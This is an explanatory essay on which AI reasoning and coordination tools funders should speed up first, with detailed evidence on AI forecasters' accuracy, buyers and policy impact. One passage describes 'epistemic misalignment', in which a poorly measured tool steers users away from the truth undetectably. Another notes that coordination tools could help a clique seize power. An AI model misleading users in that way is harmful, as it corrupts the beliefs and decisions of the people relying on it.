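# Which AI tools for reasoning and coordination should be accelerated first?

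## What is being chosen, and by what criteria?

An *epistemic AI application* is an AI tool meant to help people form accurate beliefs or reach well-informed joint decisions. It might estimate how likely an event is, gather research findings on a question, check a claim against the record, or help two sides settle on terms. Some funders, researchers and founders think such tools could improve the decisions that governments and companies make about advanced AI, which they regard as a possible threat to human survival. Their money and staff are limited, so they have to choose which tools to speed up first, and they disagree on the order.

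Six kinds of tool are the main candidates:

- Forecasting tools take a question about the future and return a probability. A family with train tickets for Friday could ask how likely it is that the drivers' strike will go ahead.
- Research synthesis tools find the studies on a question and combine them into one account of what they show. A parent could ask whether honey eases a child's cough and get the results of the trials, with the weak trials marked.
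- Argument mapping tools lay out the claims in a dispute, show which claims rest on which, and look for the *crux*, a claim such that learning whether it is true would substantially narrow the disagreement. Two sisters who quarrel over selling their late mother's house might find that they differ only about what the roof will cost.
- Negotiation support tools help parties with different interests find terms that each prefers to no deal. A tenant who wants a longer lease and a landlord who wants fewer empty months may have a bargain available that neither has thought to propose.
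- Consensus-finding tools collect the views of many people and draft or pick out statements that most of them can accept, including people who usually disagree. Eighty households could settle what to do with a shared courtyard without getting eighty people into a room.
- Fact-checking tools compare a claim with the evidence and report whether it holds up. Someone about to share a photograph of a flooded airport could learn that it shows a different airport, years ago.

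The categories overlap. A good forecast needs some research synthesis, and a useful consensus tool has to identify what people disagree about. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, groups the tools differently again in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It puts forecasting under "strategic awareness", claim-checking under "collective epistemics", and negotiation and group facilitation under "coordination tech".

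### Why speed up any of them?

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt 2025, Forethought) argues that the market has gaps and takes time to work, so funders may be able to get useful AI tools built sooner. Money and talent are pouring into AI because there are more opportunities than people pursuing them, which means some useful tools are unbuilt at any given time. The paper concedes much of the objection that someone will build these tools anyway, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades.

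The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier a tool of a given quality comes into use because of deliberate effort, compared with what would have happened anyway. If a team ships a forecasting product a year before its nearest rival, but the rival would have moved faster in the team's absence, the speed-up is less than a year. The paper suggests that the speed-up may be a few weeks or months for the most lucrative or fashionable applications, but could be many months or even years where incentives are weak, the product is hard to picture, or something other than AI stands in the way.

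According to the paper, speeding up a tool by even a few months can be worthwhile when AI is improving fast, because a tool that lags the best models by months may be far weaker than one that keeps up with them. In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob gave the example of treaty-negotiation tools whose next upgrade would arrive in a month by default. If a month brings large improvements and the negotiations are already under way, getting the upgrade early could matter a lot.

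The other reason is that a capability that protects against a risk is worth most if it arrives before the capability that creates the risk. Suppose that AI systems able to help with a new kind of cyberattack arrive in month 12, and a tool that would let rival companies agree on safeguards arrives in month 14. Accelerating the tool by three months would put it first, while accelerating it by one month would only cut the exposed period from two months to one. If the tool would otherwise have arrived in month 30, accelerating it by three months would still leave fifteen months of exposure. Arriving first may not be enough, because people need time to build other things on top of a new capability, as the paper notes in a footnote. For example, a negotiation tool that is ready in month 11 does little good if the companies' lawyers take half a year to accept it.

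*Differential acceleration* means speeding up chosen beneficial AI applications relative to other AI capabilities, especially risky ones. Its proponents mostly prefer it to slowing the risky ones down because one team can build a tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas a delay usually fails unless competitors join in.

The reasoning is sound, but it rests on the authors' reading of the AI industry in early 2025, not on any measurement of what the market leaves undone. Some later support comes from Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which argues that for many of these tools, a lack of development effort is now a bigger obstacle than the quality of the underlying models. This is again the organisation's own judgement, and it does not identify which tools are short of effort, which a funder needs to know.

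There are several ways for the effort to come to nothing. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists them with some candour. Philanthropic money may only displace commercial money that would have done the same work. Cheaper automation may later let anyone reproduce in an afternoon what a team spent a year on. Or the technology may change underneath the project, as happened to older machine translation systems when deep learning arrived. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, that a temporary lead can still fall at a crucial time, and that funders can aim at work the market pays for badly or that is slow to automate. The reply works only for funders who choose well, which is why the choice among tools matters so much. (Lukas Finnveden's related test of whether an improvement will outlast the next models belongs with the question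 of neglect.)

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name four ways to speed up a tool. Builders can improve *data and evaluation* by collecting examples of good work for models to learn from, or by writing a benchmark, a standard test that gives developers a target. They can improve *scaffolding*, the software around a model that splits a task into steps and connects the model to search and other tools. Vaintrob recalled a late 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch that scaffolding, fine-tuning and better prompting together could help as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in training. *Compute allocation* means persuading companies or governments to devote processing power to these tools, which matters more as AI systems do more of the research. The fourth is *adoption*, which includes making decent interfaces, building a trustworthy name, and getting institutions ready to use the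 tool.

### Four criteria

*Neglectedness* is how little money and labour a tool attracts, and will attract, relative to its social value. A field with three small teams today is not neglected if a large company is about to enter it. Useful evidence includes current spending, the number of serious teams, and above all who the paying customers are. Vaintrob suggests looking for tools that provide public goods, or whose natural users, such as government officials, will not spend much on technology. An empty field alone is weak evidence of neglect, since builders also avoid ideas that do not work.

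*Verifiability* is how cheaply, quickly and reliably one can tell whether a tool's output is right. The best evidence of it is *ground truth*, an independent answer to score the output against. Forecasting has ground truth because a question about next month's inflation figure gets an answer next month. Over many such questions, anyone can check the tool's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. If a tool instead writes scenarios about 2030, as Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out, nobody can check whether they are informative until 2030, and substitutes such as testing the method on past events only partly help.

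A tool whose quality is hard to verify is both harder to build and more dangerous to build carelessly. Developers improve what they can score, so a tool with good ground truth will get better faster. Where the scoring is poor, a tool may get better at the wrong thing. Forethought gives the example of a tool for clarifying concepts, whose users can easily mistake a satisfying answer for one that really clarifies. It calls the resulting danger *epistemic misalignment*: a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect, because nobody could measure its quality properly. A funder need not avoid such tools, since a better way of measuring them may be what is missing.

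A tool is *dual-use* if it can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. All six tools are dual-use to some degree, so the useful evidence is comparative. It shows who gains most from each tool, whether their opponents can get it too, whether the harmful use requires a special version, and whether anyone has already misused something similar. Forethought calls its own forecasting and analysis tools "double-edged swords". It worries that people could use them to plot at others' expense, and that whoever can afford the most computing power will get the best foresight. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. They add that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

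*Relevance to AI risk decisions* is the criterion most likely to be applied too loosely, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. The relevant decisions are fairly few, and AI companies and governments make most of them: whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, when to pause, and what to agree with rivals. Good evidence of relevance would identify one of these decisions and the people who make it, and give some reason to think the tool's answer would reach them in time and could change their minds. A finding that a tool's users feel better informed is much weaker evidence.

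Forethought's forecasting sketch, published in February 2026, gives the example of a user who asks how good British AI will be in two years. Nobody could score an answer to that, so the system first turns it into questions with checkable answers, such as whether a British model will rank among the top ten on a named test. It then looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for recent information, puts a probability on each question, and explains how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. These probabilities could help a minister decide whether to sign an agreement with other AI powers, but they would be one input among many, and the minister would still have to trust them.

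In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden argues that better beliefs matter because most of the danger of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors, since hardly any powerful people want one but many underestimate the risk. He says his own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal estimate of the effect of better beliefs, and it doesn't cover whether any of the six tools would produce them. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* goes further and suggests that AI advisers, if they became good enough at strategy, might conclude that letting AI systems improve themselves without control is too dangerous, and help people bring about a pause.

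Coordination tools need a different argument, because accurate beliefs do not remove bad incentives. Two companies may both see that racing is dangerous and race anyway, each expecting the other to. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think automated negotiation could help companies and states find an alternative that each side prefers, and commit to it. Informed proponents rank the tools differently partly because they disagree about how much weight to give that route compared with better forecasts or better research.

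### Does speeding up a tool speed up AI?

One objection to accelerating any of these tools is that it could leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, when people who fear advanced AI generally want more. Work on epistemic applications could shorten that time by bringing in investment or producing techniques that make AI systems better at everything. The tools would then be helping with a problem they had made more urgent. Even a benchmark can have this effect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that optimising for one task may improve performance on others, and they prefer measures that spill over less.

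In its appendix, Forethought argues that some applications, such as automated negotiation, lie at the edge of AI progress. Work on these could shorten timelines by adding to excitement about AI, but it could also lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the direct benefits and harms of a well-chosen tool would matter more. This is plausible for a small project, but opposing effects need not cancel, and the appendix gives no estimate of their sizes.

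Other applications could significantly speed up AI progress, and Forethought accepts that this is a downside. The expected benefit of having such a tool earlier must then be weighed against the expected benefit of the preparation time lost. Someone who thinks each month of delay is very valuable will approve fewer tools than someone who thinks the world would waste the month. Forethought does not try to settle that dispute in the appendix, and says that no single answer is likely to satisfy everyone.

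Finnveden gives some reasons to think that AI's ability to *understand* the world (forecasting, policy, strategy) could improve at a different rate from its ability to *build* new technology (coding, AI research, robotics). Building usually gives quicker feedback and splits more neatly into specialised parts, while understanding depends more on messy evidence from many fields and is more often distorted by political bias. Methods that help with one may therefore do less for the other, though he admits exceptions to all of these contrasts. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance faster.

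Research synthesis looks like one of the exceptions. Forethought's example of an application that might speed up AI progress is the automation of research in one field, which could help automate research in another. A tool that reads and combines studies well for a doctor may do the same for an engineer at an AI company, and anyone who funds it should count that as a drawback.

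## How accurate are AI forecasters, and who is already paying for them?

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through research and turns its answers into one probability. Take the family with train tickets for Friday. A typical system would go through these steps:

1. *Question.* "Will the trains run?" is too vague to score. The user or the software rewrites it with a deadline and a test, such as whether the operator will cancel more than half of Friday's services because of the strike.
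2. *Retrieval.* The program searches the news and other sources, keeps what is recent and relevant, and passes it to the model.
3. *Base rate.* The model looks for how often comparable things have happened. If the union has called twenty strikes and gone ahead with twelve, the starting point is 60%. News that talks resumed yesterday might bring that down to 45%.
4. *Several runs.* The program repeats the reasoning, with the same model or with different ones. Five runs might give 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 80%.
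5. *Aggregation.* The program combines the runs, often by taking the median, which here is 45%. The stray 80% would have pulled a plain average up to 50%.

The family then sees 45%, usually with an explanation. Cassi AI, one of the strongest developers, uses another language model to read the reasoning from the separate runs and then set the final number.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that holds tournaments for bots, gives its in-house bots a standard set of instructions. The model must state how much time is left and what the outcome will be if nothing changes, then describe one scenario that leads to a No and one that leads to a Yes. The instructions also recommend giving extra weight to the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. This advice suits questions about events such as train strikes but may make forecasts about AI less accurate.

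The process is quick. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had divided the work among three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, partly because at least 200 viruses cause colds and no one routinely counts cases.

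### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters, one bold and one cautious, on three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Score | Cautious forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the strike go ahead? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
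| Will petrol get dearer this month? | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will the mayor resign by June? | No (0) | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.19 |

The bold forecaster wins narrowly, even though she was badly wrong about the mayor. If she had said 95% there, that answer would have scored 0.90 and raised her average to 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. When differences are this small, it takes a great many questions to separate skill from luck, so three cannot show who is better.

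### The newest results

The fairest regular contest between people and machines is probably the Metaculus bot tournament, because it uses fresh human forecasts every time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten selected human forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, and compared those bots' combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

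| Season | Bot team's score against the Pro team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress in the first four seasons, and then the gap between them and the Pros almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap far too small to count as a human win (p = 0.935). Some individual Pros still outscored every bot, including nine of the ten in the spring and four in the summer.

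Most bots are not nearly this good. When Wilson pooled all 274 of the summer bots, the score against the Pros fell to −12.08, so a buyer cannot assume that every product sold as "AI forecasting" is as good as a Pro. It is also unclear why some bots do better than others. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) found no notable difference between eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups. But spring 2026 was the first season in which none of the simple in-house bots reached the top ten, which suggests that the extra engineering in more complex bots has started to improve their forecasts.

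ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the outcome. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. On the platform questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

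"Indistinguishable" here means that the test did not detect a difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The superforecasters' forecasts also date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of machines that answered different questions later. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

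Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticizes the comparison on several grounds. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in practice they discuss and revise them. ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price for each platform question. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given, as one would expect if it mostly copied them.

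A pseudonymous analyst has since measured how far copying gets a forecaster. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's own data and its own scale, the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the Brier score and turns it round so that 100 is perfect and 50 is what constant answers of 50% would earn. In August 2026 the scores on platform questions looked like this:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
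|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who simply repeated the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this does not overturn the claim of parity. It does change what the parity is about. For most questions about AI risk there is no busy market to consult, and without one the baseline models did barely better than a coin. (Those models also lack the search tools of the best entries, so 51.5 understates what a good system could do unaided.)

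In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

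The Cup is weaker evidence than the bot tournaments, because anyone can enter and many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, reports that one of Metaculus's simple in-house bots placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Even so, other entrants' low participation does not easily explain a first place, and that result fits what the summer tournament found. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters.

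### The questions that are hard to score

The evidence so far covers forecasts only a few months ahead. The spring tournament's questions all resolved between January and May, and the Cup lasts four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out in the spring that the resolved ForecastBench questions lean towards the shortest horizons. Human forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Nobody has comparable data for AI over several years, because good AI forecasters have not existed that long. The 7% estimate for colds in 2040 may be excellent, but it can't be scored for another fourteen years.

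Waiting for questions to resolve does not always help much either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term risks to humanity, including those from AI. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on them. People most wanted to know which group to trust on the long-term risks, and these results gave no strong reason to prefer either.

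Accuracy is also hard to measure for forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that an AI system causes a certain kind of catastrophe by 2035, and another gives 10%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the second forecaster scores less than a hundredth of a point worse despite giving ten times the probability. It would take about thirty independent cases of this kind, all without a catastrophe, to provide decent evidence against the 10% forecast, and we can't observe advanced AI arriving thirty independent times.

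Many useful questions for AI policy are also *conditional*. A minister might want to know how likely a serious accident is if the country requires licences for the largest training runs, and how likely it is otherwise. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, because the country will either require licences or not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's researchers in 2026, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and still ranked the systems below top superforecasters.

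Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Governments are more likely to pass a licensing law after a frightening incident, so accidents might be more common in the futures with the law even if the law caused none of them. To estimate the law's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ in whether the law passes but are alike in everything else that matters. An AI could work through the thousand or so combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which no human team would want to do, but someone would still have to check the result. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. No one knows whether skill at this in a game carries over to international politics.

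AI progress seems to be a question without a precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. They gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026, and the blog counts this among their failures. Some of the experts think the forecasters have had a run of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to rise together and a forecaster who is wrong about one will be wrong about the rest. Others suspect the method of starting from the base rate and adjusting a little, which works for elections and oil prices but may fail for a technology that keeps breaking its own trend. The institute's researchers said that telling the AI to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem, because the AI just raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow.

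Forethought argues in its forecasting sketch that base rates help least on some of the most important questions. It suggests testing forecasting methods on models trained only on text from before a certain date. In principle, researchers could ask a model whose knowledge ends in 1990 to forecast events in 2015, then score its answers immediately. But later information can leak into the training data, and a model trained on so much less text might be a poor proxy for current ones.

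### Who is paying

Traders were the first to buy AI forecasts, because they can make money from a good forecast without persuading anyone else. A co-founder of the start-up Preseen called hedge funds "the quickest buyers" in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Some customers of the British start-up Mantic use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of its sector might develop, and it has worked for the British government.

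Some developers bet for themselves. FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market, between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. The second figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because growing money 55,000-fold that quickly requires repeatedly staking most of it, and newspapers rarely cover the people who lost money doing so. But it is excellent evidence of demand, since stories like this attract builders and investors.

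Documented investment in AI forecasting is still modest by the AI industry's standards. The four start-ups that Liang's bot beat in the Cup had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and takes ten minutes.

The frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, contribute mainly by making those models better for every purpose. xAI and Google DeepMind also enter their own systems in ForecastBench, and Metaculus covers bot makers' model costs with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. How fast general models catch up with specialised forecasters matters more to a funder. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

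Public-interest funding pays for much of the work of measuring AI forecasters' accuracy. Metaculus (2026), a public benefit corporation, offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes. That is small compared with what the start-ups have raised, but it seems to attract good bots, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best in the spring tournament.

### What a funder could still add

On this evidence, there is little reason to fund another general-purpose forecaster. If the specialised systems are six months ahead of the ordinary ones, a successful project would bring better forecasts forward by about six months at most, and by less if a start-up or an individual would have built the same thing in the meantime. The project would also compete with investors in the part of the field where forecasts can be scored soonest.

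Public access is a better candidate. A hedge fund that publishes its forecasts gives away its advantage, so the strongest systems may produce a great deal of knowledge that only their customers see (the discussion of misuse covers the harm this could do). Funding public forecasts looks inexpensive. At $5 a forecast, answering 500 questions about AI risk afresh every week would cost $130,000 a year, less than the Metaculus prize money. The funder's main expense would be the staff who choose the questions, check the reasoning and publish the record, including the misses.

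The choice of questions matters because customers will pay for some AI forecasts and not others. A chip company has good reason to pay for the odds of new export controls. It is hard to name a customer for the odds that a third AI company would keep to a pause that two others had agreed to, or that an outside inspector would notice if that company cheated. Before any system can answer such questions, someone has to give them deadlines and clear criteria for judging the answers, and commercial developers have little reason to do this work. People who work on AI safety, some of whom make grants and write policy proposals, would be a willing audience, as Astral Codex Ten notes. It is much less certain that ministers and company heads would act on the answers.

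But an AI forecaster that is as good as a Pro on Tesla deliveries may still be poor on AI, and publishing 500 of its forecasts a week would spread the error further. The best use of money may therefore be to find out which questions AI forecasters answer poorly. That would require tests in which they can't rely on a market price, large numbers of conditional questions, and new human teams who can talk to one another and revise their forecasts. It would also require a separate published record for forecasts of AI progress, so that users can check whether the long run of underestimates has ended before they rely on the next forecast. The institute has begun work on the conditional questions and expects a better measure within months. Traders need this less, because they can stick to the questions on which their systems already make money.

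## Do better forecasts change decisions?

A good forecast helps only if someone acts on it. In 2026, around the time a major funder closed its forecasting programme, people who fund, make and sell forecasts publicly debated how often that happens.

The funder was Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In late 2025 it invited proposals for AI tools that would improve forecasting and "sound reasoning", such as fact-checkers and argument analysers. It planned to spend about $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The *Request for Proposals* said that Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about the other tools and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

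On 25 February 2026, after applications had closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason in either notice, so outsiders can't tell from the closure whether it had lost confidence in forecasting. In March, its call for courses, fellowships and conferences still listed forecasting and AI for epistemics among its interests, according to *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre.

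### Is forecasting overrated?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* appeared in spring 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Its author, Marcus, was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction platform, for about a year. He points out that he is arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

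Marcus estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he thinks that much money should have produced visible results. Animal charities can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and malaria charities to about 200,000 lives saved. He sees little evidence that a forecast has ever improved an important decision.

He thinks this is because enthusiasts ask how forecasting could improve decisions, when they should pick a problem and ask which tool would solve it. He compares them to people who went looking for uses for blockchain. If forecasts were so valuable, he argues, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but the money has gone to platforms and software. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because it is a fun game that makes players feel they are improving the world's judgement.

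The $100 million is a rough total from grant records, and it contains at least one error. Someone from the Swift Centre, a British organisation that sells forecasting projects and training, said it had never received the millions Marcus attributed to it, and he accepted the correction. Other commenters gave figures that are hard to reconcile. One estimated that AI-focused funders grant perhaps $10 million a year for forecasting, even on a generous definition, while another reported that Coefficient Giving's fund alone had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The argument would still hold if the total were much smaller, because it depends on the lack of results.

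Most of this money paid for human forecasting, so it is weak evidence about how good AI forecasts will be, but better evidence about demand for forecasts. Superforecasters were producing good probabilities long before AI could. If officials rarely used those, they may also ignore equally good ones from AI.

### The reply, and the evidence nobody can see

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, responded in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*. He disclosed his stake as co-founder of the institute, which by Marcus's count has received tens of millions of dollars. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies. He could give few details because of confidentiality.

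The easiest of his examples to check is a grant programme. In the institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on whether this happened. The institute was told that this helped inspire Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks, and the programme's public description cites the tournament. The decision is documented, but a research funder choosing to pay for more research, partly on the advice of an institute whose work it also pays for, is very different from a minister changing a policy.

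Rosenberg also lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, reports by the think tank RAND and major newspapers. He argues that forecasting should be compared with think tanks and data providers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. That is reasonable, but it only shows that forecasting is comparable to other work whose effects are uncertain.

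He wrote that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress have underwhelmed him, and that he wishes he could tell decision-makers whom to trust. His panels have included few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it hard to test that view against more gradual ones. He added that the institute struggles to fit its policy forecasts to what decision-makers need. The impact of this research has been "far from the dream" he had for it, he wrote, and he is unsure whether it will have enough in future.

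Marcus replied that people find it hard to doubt work that pays their salary, and he offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private cases. He also asked the institute to estimate what each changed decision was worth and how much more likely its forecasts had made the change. Rosenberg told another critic that the institute's funders had seen and assessed its case studies. This is better than no scrutiny, but outsiders can't check the assessment, and the funders have past grants to defend.

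Another commenter questioned whether the influence was worth having, since informing the AI companies' scaling policies achieves little if the policies are poor or the companies ignore them when money is at stake. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly assessed the risks of AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks and which safeguards would reduce them. He did not say what any company did differently as a result.

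Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in a platform that collects forecasts of research results, suggested pooling the private cases and making rough estimates. She could think of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made that portion 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year. If either figure were 0.1%, the gain would be $1 million. An organisation could estimate how much of its spending forecasts inform by tracking which of its teams use them, but it would be much harder to find out how much more effective they make that spending.

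### What happens to a probability in a ministry

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the Swift Centre's executive director, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, describes the obstacles to using forecasts in government. Some ministers the director worked with could not read a graph properly. If an official puts a bare percentage into advice for a minister, a senior colleague or the minister's private office will probably send the advice back as too technical. If the percentage does reach the minister, the minister may not know what to do with it.

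According to the Swift Centre's director, the British government and American intelligence closed their internal forecasting markets, while funders kept paying for platforms and long reports. Most officials the director asked about those reports laughed and said they had no time to read them. The Swift Centre sells training and advice, so it gains if funders move money from research to working with officials. The account is still useful because it describes how forecasts fail to reach the people making decisions.

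The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials did want workshops, the director writes, but no funder would pay for them or for the six months needed to get through procurement. In the debate under Marcus's post, the Swift Centre added that it earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions, has worked with AI laboratories, and is advising a British minister's team. Paying customers are better evidence than citations because they could spend the money on something else, though they might still pay for advice and then do what they had always intended.

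One participant in the debate had watched companies ignore very accurate forecasts of product demand and budget overruns. Acting on the forecasts would have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control, so more accuracy would not have helped.

Traders act on forecasts, as the market for AI forecasting shows, because they can compare a forecast with a price. If a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, someone who trusts a forecast of 60% knows to buy it. A minister with a 60% forecast has no such price, so the forecast alone doesn't settle the decision.

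Researchers designing experiments are in a similar position to traders. They need to guess the size of an effect to decide how many people to recruit, and Vivalt says she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts for this. Marcus had suggested that asking three smart people works as well as a formal forecast. In Vivalt's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further small adjustments removed about 60% of the remainder, leaving about 16% of the original. Her example shows that forecasts can guide a real decision, but choosing a sample size is a technical matter with few political stakes.

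A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made many forecasting grants, came to see the forecasting process as the main benefit of such grants. Before a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the investigator interviewed people in the field, and almost all of them saw good forecasts as nearly a side effect. They valued the process because it makes a group choose useful questions and brings its disagreements into the open. The Swift Centre's director agrees, and says the benefit comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart.

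### What makes a forecast useful

A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C/L. The family with train tickets for Friday can buy backup coach tickets for £60. Without them, the family will have to pay £200 for a taxi if the trains stop. The coach tickets are worth buying if the chance of a strike is above 60/200, or 30%, so the family should buy them whether an AI forecaster gives 45% or a better one gives 55%. Extra accuracy is worth something to them only if it might bring the forecast below 30%. This is why the Founders Pledge investigator sees little point in paying for more precision. As far as the investigator knows, no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%.

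Forecasts about AI policy can be accurate without changing any decisions. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop on who will build a certain kind of very advanced AI system. The central forecast was a 34% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%, so the report recommends preparing for both a government-led project and a private one. A forecast of 20% or 50% would have supported the same advice. The participants also forecast that, if the government did lead, there was a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project instead of a civilian agency. This is more useful to someone drafting rules for such a project, because it shows that they can't count on civilian control.

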